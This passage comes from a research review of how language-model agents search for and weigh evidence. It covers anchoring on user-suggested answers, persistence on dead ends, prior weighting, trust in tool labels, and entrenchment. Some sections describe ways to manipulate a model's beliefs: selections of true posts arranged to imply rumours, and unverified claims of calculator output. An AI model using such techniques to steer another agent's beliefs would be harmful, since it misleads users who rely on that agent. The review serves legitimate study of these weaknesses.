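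| Model | Search for evidence against: opened | Search for evidence against: correct | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

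The instruction to search for opposing evidence worked well for the models that hadn't been finding it. Sol regained 40.0 of the 42.0 points it had lost. The instruction to read both sides helped Luna and Sol only about half as much, perhaps because it applied only to candidates the agent had already seen. An agent whose results page lists only Corvane can follow that instruction and still never learn about Vantiel.

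When told to search for counter-evidence, MiniMax opened more of it but became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't establish why. The instruction's wording may be responsible, because it requires an agent that has correctly settled on Vantiel to look for evidence against Vantiel, and every world contained three documents with such evidence. A model that is poor at telling good records from bad ones could then abandon the right answer. Measuring only how many opposing documents MiniMax opened would have made the instruction look successful.

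GLM-5 showed the reverse, becoming 30.1 points more accurate while opening hardly any more counter-evidence. It gained more than the 21.2 points it had lost because of the wrong name, so the instruction must have done more than cancel the user's influence. GLM-5 had declined to choose in about a fifth of trials even without a planted name, and the instruction may have made it more willing to decide. It may also have led the model to compare the documents more carefully.

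These results don't yet support adding such an instruction to every agent. Xiao and Yu describe the tests as exploratory, and they didn't try the instructions when the user had suggested the correct name. Users who suggest an answer may often be right, and looking for evidence against a correct suggestion could do harm.

### Staying on a dead end

An agent can also neglect other evidence because it is committed to a line of search, even when it has no answer in mind. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that require several steps, such as which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. An agent can find the answer through a delegation to the Trials, whose leader, Dagny Hollman, was the curator. She left her employer in 1951 to set up a new organisation, which a founding record identifies as Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents leads from the organising committee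 to a company called Meridian Analytics, but never connects to the answer.

Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu added to its context a record of up to ten earlier searches along the dead end. They wrote these steps themselves, but each result was what the search tool would have returned. For comparison, other agents received a record of ten searches about unrelated documents in the same world, with the same structure and nearly the same length. The agent then had twelve calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

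With no earlier searches, every model changed strategy in every trial. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 87% of trials after the neutral history and in 23.5% after ten dead-end steps. The length of the history therefore explains 13 points of its decline, and the content of the dead end explains the other 63.5. Much of the decline had already appeared after two dead-end steps.

Qwen3-Next was an outlier. Seven of the other models changed strategy less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, by between 3.6 and 17.4 points (15 points for Opus 5). MiniMax M2.5 changed strategy in every trial. Whether the researchers described the earlier work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference to any model.

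Xiao and Yu treat this as a counterpart to sunk cost, the human tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. But their prompt also told the agent to continue the investigation "from where you left off". Read literally, that instruction keeps the agent on the dead end after a dead-end history, but gives it no particular direction after the neutral history. Qwen3-Next may have followed the instruction more literally than the other models did. Giving the agent an identical history followed only by the question would help show whether this is the reason.

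The researchers also tried a version without invented history, in which the tool steered the agent's first five searches towards the dead end and then returned to normal. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, but it changed strategy in 24 of those. This suggests that it doesn't always stay on a dead end, although the 25 trials may be unrepresentative because the agent had chosen to keep searching. In the other 175 trials, it stopped before the tool returned to normal, so it had no chance to find anything better. Opus 5 reached a normal search in all but one trial and changed strategy in 85% of those.

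### Agents with political personas

In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) studied agents that chose whom to consult. They told each of 50 agents to act as a person with particular political views and to say whether a sentence contained a "Merlin" pattern, a task with no political content. They had assigned the pattern to sentences at random, so an agent couldn't work it out from the text, but it could learn how often each of four other sources was right and how often each shared the agent's political views.

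In the most revealing cases, the agent could consult either a politically like-minded source that was right half the time or a dissimilar one that was right 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the like-minded source in 72% of these cases, Qwen 2.5 72B in 83%, and Llama 3 70B in 89%. A like-minded source can be the better choice, as the laptop example showed, but that argument doesn't apply here, because political agreement had nothing to do with the pattern and the like-minded source did no better than chance.

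Borah and colleagues modelled their study on a 2019 experiment in which people also sought advice from politically like-minded but less competent sources. The agents were playing committed partisans, so they may have made this typical partisan mistake because it fit the role, and they might choose differently without that role.

Reminding the agents to pick the source more likely to be right reduced the share of like-minded choices to 67% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for Qwen 2.5, but only to 88% for Llama 3. The agents may have stayed in character despite the reminder. They may also have misjudged which source was more accurate, as people did in the 2019 experiment.

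One result fits poorly with the simplest version of the role-play explanation. When the researchers also told the agents that they were open-minded citizens who empathise with people of other political affiliations, like-minded choices rose to 91% for Llama 3 and 95% for Qwen 2.5, and fell slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Agents that were only playing a role should have become more willing to consult the other side. Borah and colleagues say this needs further analysis. All three models are old, and a search agent doesn't normally have a political persona. To find out whether such agents favour like-minded sources of their own accord, an experimenter would have to measure which political views a current model expresses, then offer it the same choice without assigning it any views.

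## How do agents revise beliefs when the evidence is given to them?

When someone else supplies an agent's evidence, it can reach a wrong answer because the evidence is misleading or because the agent weighs it badly, but not because the agent searched badly.

In 2024, Wan and colleagues studied which features of a text convince a language model. The same year, Xie and colleagues found that models readily accept coherent outside evidence but favour evidence that matches what they remember from training. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a model with good reason to think that a treaty dates from 1921 should find a page that gives that date more believable than one that gives 1934. Whether the preference is too strong depends on how confident the model was before it saw the evidence, which researchers have since begun to measure.

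### A formula for the revised answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers to a question before and after showing it a proposed answer. They ran more than ten million trials across eight subject areas on twelve open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The main test used arithmetic questions and nine of the models. In one example, the question is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator gives 137, but the correct answer is 127.

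Kawada and Kellis describe the change with a formula that gives each answer a score:

score = (probability before the report)^w × e^t

Each answer's new probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The exponent w is the prior weight, which sets how much of the model's earlier preference among the answers remains. The evidence tilt, t, is the boost the report gives to its proposed answer. For every other answer, t is zero, so e^t is 1.

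The formula is Bayes' rule if w is 1 and the tilt reflects the calculator's reliability. If w is 0, the answers the model had favoured have no effect, and its new belief depends only on the report.

Suppose a model starts with the probabilities in the second column below, and a report multiplies the score of the answer it proposes by 6.

| Answer | Before | 137 reported, w = 1 | 137 reported, w = 0.5 | 138 reported, w = 1 | 138 reported, w = 0.5 |
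|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 (correct) | 64% | 36% | 21% | 53% | 29% |
| 137 | 16% | 53% | 63% | 13% | 14% |
| 117 | 16% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 138 | 4% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 43% |

With a prior weight of 0.5, the model takes the square roots of its starting figures, which gives 8, 4, 4 and 2. A report of 137 then raises the first 4 to 24, which is 63% of the new total of 38.

Whether its prior has a weight of 1 or 0.5, the model rates a report of 137 as more credible than a report of 138. This is sound, because it had already assigned 137 a higher probability. The low prior weight leads to an error when the calculator reports 138, which the model had good reason to doubt. The model still favours the correct answer, 137, at a weight of 1, but switches to 138 at a weight of 0.5.

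In the arithmetic test, all nine models had a measured prior weight between 0.20 and 0.65, so by this standard they gave their own earlier view too little weight. The tilt ranged from 7 to 36 across models, far larger than in the example. A tilt of 7 multiplies an answer's score by about 1,100.

Kawada and Kellis treat a weight of 1 as the rational standard, which means counting the model's starting probabilities in full. But a model may be right to discount those probabilities if they are overconfident. On 77 to 96% of the eligible questions, depending on the model, the model's most common wrong answer had more support than the correct one before it saw any reports. A low prior weight could therefore be a crude correction for poor starting probabilities.

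The formula is also only an approximation. Part of the boost spread to answers other than the proposed one, and the prior weight varied with the model, the subject and the source of the report. Predicting how another model will react requires measuring these numbers again. The evidence was only a proposed answer, whereas a web page usually gives reasons.

### When the source makes the same mistakes as the model

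Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 answers to find each model's most common mistake on a question. They proposed this mistake to the model, and in other trials proposed wrong answers equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models, accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual mistake 99% of the time and the other wrong answers 63 to 66% of the time.

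A source that shares the model's mistakes is therefore more dangerous than one that errs equally often but in different ways. An agent should be cautious when it asks a similar model for a second opinion, because both may make the same error.

Whether a source helps also depends on how well the model would do without it. The minimum reliability at which consulting a source pays off is:

(accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong report) ÷ (accuracy after a correct report − accuracy after a wrong report)

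Suppose a strong model is right 70% of the time alone, 95% after reading a correct report and 30% after reading a wrong one. Reports then improve its accuracy only if more than about 62% of them are correct (40 ÷ 65). For a weak model with corresponding figures of 20%, 80% and 10%, the threshold is about 14% (10 ÷ 70). A source that is right half the time would therefore help the weak model and harm the strong one.

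Being given a wrong answer close to the truth raised models' accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on questions they almost never solved alone, perhaps because it narrowed the range of plausible answers. On questions they usually solved alone, the same kind of wrong answer lowered their accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%.

An agent that could judge its own ability on each question would do best by consulting the source only when that helps. But always consulting it wasn't much worse. Kawada and Kellis estimate that, compared with this ideal, always consulting a source that is 80% reliable would lower accuracy by at most 9.5 points, while never consulting it would lower accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

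### Calculators, users and claimed calculators

Source labels affect how much a model believes a claim, as well as which items it selects. In arithmetic, all nine models accepted the same wrong number more often when it appeared as a tool's output than when it came from the user. The tool label also lowered the prior weight, which is how much a model's earlier preference counts, to between 0.00 and 0.44, compared with 0.30 to 0.85 for users' statements. Gemma-4-E4B, the smaller Gemma model, had a prior weight of 0.00 for tool outputs, so its earlier preference made no difference.

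The models accepted a wrong number more often when the user attributed it to a calculator ("my calculator showed") than when the user stated it as a belief ("I believe the answer is"). The median difference was about 18 percentage points, and it hardly depended on which tool the user named. It is sensible to trust a calculator more than a person's guess, but the models had only the user's unverified word that a calculator was used.

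Kawada and Kellis point out that anyone who can write the text can claim this extra trust. They propose that a program outside the conversation verify the tool's output using a cryptographic tag that no one could forge without the key. The tag would show that the number came from the calculator, but not that it was right.

The preference for tools wasn't universal. Llama-3.3-70B strongly favoured tools in arithmetic, but on a task that involved checking DNA strands, it was less likely to accept an answer when it was labelled as a tool's output. A label's effect on a model in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

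### Several messages in a row

Agents usually receive more than one piece of evidence. If the formula applies afresh to each message, the second message discounts both the model's original view and the effect of the first message. The original probabilities are then raised to the power w², and the first tilt is multiplied by w.

The order of the messages therefore matters. In the example above, suppose one calculator reports 137 and another reports 138, each with a factor of 6. A model with a prior weight of 1 ends at 48% for 137 and 12% for 138 in either order. With a weight of 0.5, it ends at 59% for 137 and 17% for 138 if the report of 137 comes last, and at 27% for 137 and 47% for 138 if the report of 138 comes last.

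Kawada and Kellis tested the formula by giving each of the nine models up to 300 arithmetic questions, with two messages about each question. Later messages had more influence, as predicted. When two different messages agreed, the second added less than the first, by roughly the predicted amount. Discounting the second message is an error when the sources are independent, because it should then count as much as the first.

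The main exception came when the same tool message appeared twice. The models largely ignored the second copy, although the formula as written predicts that they would count it again. Ignoring a copy is the right response, as in the example of three websites that carry one news agency report. But the repeated messages were identical, while websites often reword agency reports. The experiment doesn't show whether models would recognise a reworded report as the same evidence.

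### Able to check, but not checking

Kawada and Kellis tested whether a model rejects a proposed answer that it can tell is wrong. They used logic puzzles that list conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and ask for values that satisfy them all. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

When the twelve models were asked to solve a puzzle and given a proposed solution that broke at least one of its conditions, all of them repeated it as their own answer 93 to 100% of the time. In separate conversations, the models were asked to check the same solutions and allowed to show their working. Eleven models rejected 90 to 100% of the solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Yet when solving the puzzle, the models adopted 93 to 100% of the solutions that they rejected when checking. Qwen3-32B adopted every solution even though it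 rejected all of them when asked to check.

A model that rejected everything would also score perfectly on a set of invalid solutions. Kawada and Kellis therefore asked about individual conditions as well, including ones that the solution satisfied. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on this test, where guessing would score 50%, so most had some ability to check.

The researchers say the models use answers even after internally verifying that they are invalid. This is misleading, because the models checked the answers in a different conversation. In similar tests with physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working before answering, out of 4,096 allowed, so they probably didn't do the check at all.

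Gemma-4-31B was the exception, accepting wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to reply briefly. When it could show its working, the rate was 45% in the trials with the least working and 21% in those with the most. The researchers didn't assign the amount of working at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer working lowered the rate, but we would expect this result if checking helps.

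There is also some evidence that a model can represent a problem internally without this affecting its answer. In a Llama model, Kawada and Kellis found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished valid from invalid answers. Changing that pattern had almost no effect on the model's answer, but a similar change in a Gemma model did affect its answer.

Adopting an invalid solution may lower a weak model's accuracy only slightly. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles without help, so it would usually have been wrong anyway. A user would still be better off if the model warned that the proposed solution breaks a condition.

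### Do models change their minds by the right amount?

Kawada and Kellis's standard depends on the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Other researchers have asked models to state their beliefs and compared the changes in those beliefs with what the evidence justified. Igoe and colleagues did this with biology experiments and found that every model they tested revised its probabilities too much on average.

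Poker offers another test, because a program can calculate the chances of each type of hand. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, what its opponent might be holding in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of its beliefs with two calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also accounted for the opponent's actions, since a large bet can suggest a strong hand.

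Llama's changes in belief were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. It seems to have changed its beliefs by a similar amount whether the opponent's action revealed a lot or very little. Shrinking all of its revisions wouldn't make their size depend on the strength of the evidence.

Llama also gave weak hands a probability of 17%, while the calculation gave 66%. Its estimate largely failed to reflect how common weak hands are, which fits the low prior weights that Kawada and Kellis found. The comparison depends on the opponent strategy assumed in the program. If the opponent bluffs often, a large bet should change the estimate less.

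### Can the starting belief predict the change?

When nobody can calculate the right probability, researchers can still use the rule that an agent shouldn't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a test. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of beliefs:

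change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model becomes more entrenched in its initial view. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 80% would on average rise 5 points more than one that starts at 30%.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, considered opinions from a discussion forum, and decided from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference should accept it. Another language model read their reasoning step by step and rated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures cover a single step of reasoning,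 so the effect could grow over a longer chain.

An instruction to think critically hardly changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. In the forecasting task, larger slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts. He et al. say that entrenchment reduces accuracy, but a correlation can't establish that.

Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the positive slopes. If a starting belief is rated too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. A systematic error is a more plausible explanation. Reasoning often begins tentatively and ends with a verdict, so later steps could receive more extreme ratings even if the model would have given the same answer from the start. The test also misses some faults, because a model that raised every belief by 10 points would have a slope of zero.

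The larger limitation for search agents is that the models received no new evidence while they reasoned. He and colleagues say that their study covers only internal reasoning. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same principle to a series of answers that a model generates itself, also without outside evidence.

Entrenchment during reasoning is compatible with the low prior weights in arithmetic. A model could become more committed to its view while reasoning alone, and still abandon that view too easily when a calculator gives a different answer.

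### When every item is true

A one-sided selection of true statements can mislead even an agent that updates correctly on each of them, as the example of the six favourable studies showed. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such selections mislead models. They used Twitter rumours about six public events, including the 2014 siege of a Sydney café and the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. For each rumour, a group of language models selected material from true reports and arranged it into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact.

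The model under test first read the posts and interpreted them. It then learned the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts hadn't established.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with further experiments. Its main results for the fourteen models are nearly identical to those in the first paper, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Across 1,090 rumours, the eight proprietary models accepted 74.4% on average and the six open models 70.3%. Rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), the newest Claude model in the test, to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku (2024). None of the fourteen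 is a leading model from 2026.

These rates probably overstate how easily the models are misled. The models could answer only "true" or "false", so they couldn't say that the posts were suggestive but inconclusive. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting them wasn't always a factual error. Some also took very little inference to reach from the posts. For example, the posts about the Germanwings plane crash reported that radar had lost the signal and then gave a time of 9:39, and the rumour was that the plane had disappeared from radar at 9:39. The claim that every post was true rests largely on checks by GPT-4.1-mini, which also wrote the posts.

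Much of the effect came from how the posts were written and arranged. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure but 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Both versions drew on the same pool of reports, so refining the slanted selection evidently made it much more persuasive.

The first paper also argues that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the direct evidence is thin. In tests that used only the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, an instruction to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 points in one small open model and, according to the second paper's corrected figure, by 6.8 points in another.

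### Which posts changed the models' minds?

In the second paper, Hu and colleagues measured how much each post on its own changed a model's belief in the rumour. Across six open models, removing the most influential post from the full series reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the series on average, compared with 4.8% for another post chosen at random. The influential posts had little consistent effect when the researchers inserted them into ordinary reporting about the same event, so their influence depended on the posts around them.

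Strong influence isn't by itself a sign of manipulation. The researchers also invented small worlds in which they could check whether a set of statements established a conclusion. Posts that established the conclusion produced patterns of influence similar to those of posts that only suggested it. A filter that removed the most influential items would therefore remove good evidence too.

The models' familiarity with the real events doesn't seem to explain the results either. In three models, replacing real names with invented ones in otherwise identical posts changed beliefs less than having the posts written again from scratch.

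Having more models judge the same posts didn't stop them from accepting most of the rumours. Five copies of a model, deciding by majority vote, accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate model that read the posts and all five copies' reports accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. The five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

Hu and colleagues also tried a warning system that checked whether any single post directly established the claim. If none did, the system could warn the model and suggest the answer "uncertain". The share of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in a version with invented names and newly written posts.

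The benefit is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 66.4%. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour. With the warnings, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% in the version with invented names, where results were best. The system also found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims in the version with real names, so it risks making models reject correct conclusions that depend on several posts together.

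A slanted selection of ordinary news articles can also change what models write. Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues found that selective exposure to articles from left- and right-leaning outlets significantly affected what models wrote about topics such as immigration and crime reduction. Some change would be appropriate if the articles contained relevant facts.

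## Does it matter whether the agent found the evidence itself?

An agent has some reason to treat the same document differently depending on how it arrived. If the agent wrote the query and opened the result, it knows something about how the document was selected. If a stranger hands it six favourable studies, it should wonder how many unfavourable ones the stranger left out, so evidence it was given sometimes deserves less weight. An agent could also make the mistake of trusting a document more just because it found the document itself, which doesn't make the document more accurate.

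To see whether either happens, researchers would have to change who chose the evidence and nothing else. Most available comparisons also change how much the agent reads or what kind of material it reads.

### Free and forced choices

An early test involved slot machines instead of documents. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, choose repeatedly between two machines. Each paid either 50 cents or nothing, with a fixed chance that the model had to learn. After every choice, the researchers added the result to a list in the prompt and asked for the next one. They then looked for the learning rule that best explained the choices:

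new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

A learning rate of 0 leaves the model's estimate unchanged, and a rate of 1 replaces it with the latest payout. Schubert and colleagues fitted one rate for payouts above the estimate, which averaged 0.87, and another for payouts below it, which averaged 0.10. If Claude valued a machine at 25 cents, its estimate would therefore rise to about 47 cents after a win but fall only to 22.5 cents after a loss.

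In a second task, the model also saw what the other machine would have paid. It learned more from bad results than from good ones for the machine it hadn't chosen, so for both machines it learned faster from results that made its choice look right. The third task mixed in trials in which another player used a machine that the researchers had selected. Claude learned about equally from good and bad results in those trials. People behaved similarly in the experiments that Schubert and colleagues adapted.

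This is the most direct sign that choosing affects how a model learns, but it has several weaknesses. The forced trials changed who played as well as who chose. The researchers also inferred the learning rates from the model's choices rather than asking for its estimates. A model that tends to repeat its last choice can look as if it is ignoring losses, and the fitted rule has no separate term for this habit.

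The pattern may not be a fault in this task. When Schubert and colleagues trained small artificial agents to win as much as possible, the agents developed the same asymmetry. An agent only has to pick the better machine to win money, and it can do that with inaccurate estimates. But a search agent that reports a probability to a user needs an accurate estimate.

### Reading a book or researching it

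Geng and colleagues compared material that models were given with material they found themselves. They asked six models whether they supported or opposed 51 political proposals, such as stricter gun control. Each model then studied one of 14 works, seven conservative and seven progressive, including Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* and the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. In the reading condition, the researchers put the text into the model's context and asked for a summary. In the research condition, they gave a search agent only the title and told it to find and summarise web sources about the work. Afterwards they asked about the proposals again and repeated the tasks in which a choice of action implies a position.

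The table shows how often the models' positions changed.

| Model | Stated position, after reading | Stated position, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
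| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Stated positions changed more after reading than after research in all six models, though the gap was small for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Actions changed about equally in the two conditions, differing by less than 5 points.

The figures for actions are less certain than they look. For Grok 4, the results for individual works in the paper's appendix average 32.5% after reading, well above the 23.3% in the main results. The average after research is about 23%, so on the appendix figures Grok's actions did change more after reading than after research. Averaging the appendix results also lowers GPT-5's stated change after reading from 13.5% to 10.4%, which still leaves a large gap between reading and research.

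The two conditions differed in much more than who chose the material, so the results don't establish that models are more easily influenced by what they are given than by what they find. The supplied texts ran to 80,000 words, while the research agents mostly kept short notes, even though their prompt told them to copy each source in full. Geng and colleagues attribute the short notes to copyright restrictions set by the models' providers.

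The material also differed, because a model in the reading condition got the author's own argument, whereas web pages about a book can include descriptions, reviews and criticism. And the researchers assigned the book to agents in the research condition, so an agent researching *The Conservative Mind* could choose which pages about it to open but not whether to learn about conservatism.

Material given to the agent also varies in its effect, and can be anything from a book to summarise to an opponent trying to win an argument. In another part of the study, a second model tried to change GPT-5's mind over ten rounds of conversation. GPT-5's stated position changed in 72.7% of cases when the second model relied on facts and research, and in 54.7% after a two-sided debate. The cases were moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, chosen by the researchers because models disagreed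 about them, so the percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.

### Which parts of the text mattered?

If length explains the difference, a short text should have less effect than a long one. Geng and colleagues cut four of the works to about 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. With the two conservative works, stated positions generally changed more as the text got longer. With the two progressive works, most of the change came early, if there was any.

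They also tested whether the sentences most relevant to a political question caused the change. They used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences in each text closest to the question. In one version they replaced those sentences with a marker, and in another they gave the model only those sentences. They ran the test on Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, with ten of the political questions and six texts.

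Grok changed its position in 90% of cases with the full conservative texts, and in between 83% and 90% of cases with the relevant sentences removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text causes the change, not specific information about the topic.

A simpler explanation is that a model could miss every sentence about gun control and still infer the author's view from the rest. Two hundred sentences might come to 5,000 words, a small part of a long book, and an author who argues for a political outlook does so throughout. The other half of the test also fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion. They write that the selected sentences produced less change than the full texts, but when Grok received only the fifty most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, it changed its position in 90% of cases, the same as with the full texts. With only ten sentences,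 the figure was 77%.

This makes length a less convincing explanation of why research had so little effect on Grok. If ten sentences of a conservative author's argument can change most of its answers, short notes containing those sentences could have done so too. Perhaps the notes described the argument without making it. The test is small, though, with 30 combinations of question and text on each political side. The 90% is also far above the 51% that Grok reached with any single work in the main experiment, so these ten questions can't be typical. DeepSeek changed its answer too rarely for its results to show much.

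### Would asking twice change the answers?

Four of the six models in the table changed 9.5 to 10.8% of their stated positions after research, but much of that change could be inconsistency, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time, two independent attempts will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), even if it reads nothing in between.

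Geng and colleagues didn't include a control condition in which they repeated the questions without any reading, or after an unrelated text. They tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, but this share can't be negative, so any inconsistency in the answers will push it above zero.

The results for individual works help estimate how much of the change is real. The next table averages these results by each work's political side, for the four models with published details.

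| Model | Read conservative works | Read progressive works | Researched conservative works | Researched progressive works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 10.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | 12.6% | 9.0% |

Claude changed its stated position on about 10% of the questions in three of the four columns, and on clearly more after reading conservative works. Gemini shows a weaker version of the same pattern. We would expect roughly these results if about a tenth of both models' answers changed whenever someone asked again. GPT-5 is more consistent, and it changed so few answers after research that inconsistency can explain little of its change after reading.

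The 0-to-100 agreement ratings also suggest that reading had a real effect. After Grok read conservative works, its ratings moved away from its initial positions by an average of 10 to 56 points, depending on the work. After it read progressive works, they moved by an average of about 1 point or less. Inconsistency should affect both sets of ratings about equally, so it can't explain the difference. The models mostly leaned progressive to begin with, so the conservative works had more room to change their answers.

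Reading some of these works changed models' stated positions, and for GPT-5 and Grok it changed them more than research did. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between reading and research comes almost entirely from the conservative works. If finding evidence themselves made models resist it or trust it more, the difference should also appear with progressive works.

### Document order, with and without a search

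Xiao and Yu found what looks like the opposite pattern. When agents searched, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with reliable results. When they instead supplied all the relevant documents in the prompt, order had no detectable effect on wrong answers in nine of the ten models, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 5 points. In the tenth model, Qwen3-Next, the effect was 7.5 points.

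The two groups saw different evidence. The prompt contained three documents for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, while a searching agent could open at most two, usually one on each side. This difference is the main problem with inferring that agents pay too much attention to whatever they find first, and that they weigh evidence more evenly when someone else supplies it.

Suppose again that each document has a weight of three. A searching agent that has read one document on each side is back at even odds, so a slight preference for the first document can decide its answer. An agent that has read all five has odds of 3 to 1 for the correct answer, and the same preference won't change which answer is more likely. The order of the documents could therefore affect both agents' reasoning equally but change only the searching agent's answer.

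Searching agents also started with less to read. The results page showed nine-word snippets, and agents had to use a call to see the rest of a document, whereas the version without tools gave every document in full in the prompt. The document order differed too. In the version without tools, the researchers put either the correct or the wrong document first and shuffled the other four separately each time, while in the search version they only swapped two documents. They also ran the version without tools earlier, under an older procedure.

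Another reason for caution is that the measure counts only wrong answers, and the models without tools gave hardly any. GLM-5 gave none in either order. It answered correctly 73 times out of 200 when the correct document came first and 60 times when the wrong document came first, and otherwise declined to choose. GPT-5.6 Luna's correct answers fell from 141 to 125. An experiment that counted only wrong answers could easily miss these differences, though Xiao and Yu don't report whether the differences could be due to chance.

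Other experiments show that the order of evidence can matter when someone else supplies it. Kawada and Kellis gave models pairs of messages about arithmetic questions, and the later message had more influence. Five documents of a sentence or two each, with a majority on one side, may just be an easy case.

The effect of document order can also depend on how strictly the tool-call limit is enforced. An earlier version of the experiment checked the limit only once per turn, so a model could exceed it by making several calls at once. In that version, document order changed Opus 5's rate of wrong answers by 7 points, compared with 36 points when the program checked every call. Stricter checking made little difference for most of the other models, but at least for Opus 5, much of the effect seems to depend on how much the agent can read before it has to answer.

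### Why the two comparisons seem to disagree

Geng and colleagues measured how far answers moved after the model read something, and their results seem to show that imposed evidence has more influence. Xiao and Yu compared two agents that received the same documents in different orders, and their results seem to show that agents are more easily swayed when they search. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things.

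In both studies, the model that was given its evidence had more to read. In the political experiment, the extra text came from one side. An agent that starts undecided should be 75% sure after one document with a weight of three, and 96% sure after three such documents that are independent and agree. More one-sided material should therefore change its answer more. In the order experiment, the extra text covered both sides but mostly supported the correct answer, which should make the order matter less.

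The amount and balance of the evidence could therefore explain both results even if choosing the evidence had no effect, but the results don't rule out such an effect. For example, if agents gave extra weight to evidence they had found, the changes in the political experiment's research condition would have been even smaller without that extra weight, and the experiment could not have detected this.

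### Does the agent favour its own work?

Researchers can also keep the evidence the same and change only what they tell the agent about where it came from. Xiao and Yu did this with the dead-end searches described earlier. They listed the same searches in the prompt and introduced them either as "the work you have done so far" or as the notes of a previous assistant. If agents were attached to their own work, they should have abandoned it less often than someone else's.

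No model showed a detectable difference, and for eight of the ten, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next had the largest difference. It changed strategy 8 points less often when the work was presented as someone else's, though this could be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that calling past work "yours" has little effect in this situation. It is weaker evidence about agents that really did the work, because the researchers wrote all the steps, and a model may treat a summary of invented work as just another part of the prompt. Abandoning a line of search is also different from revising a belief, since the notes recorded queries and documents but no conclusion for the agent to defend.

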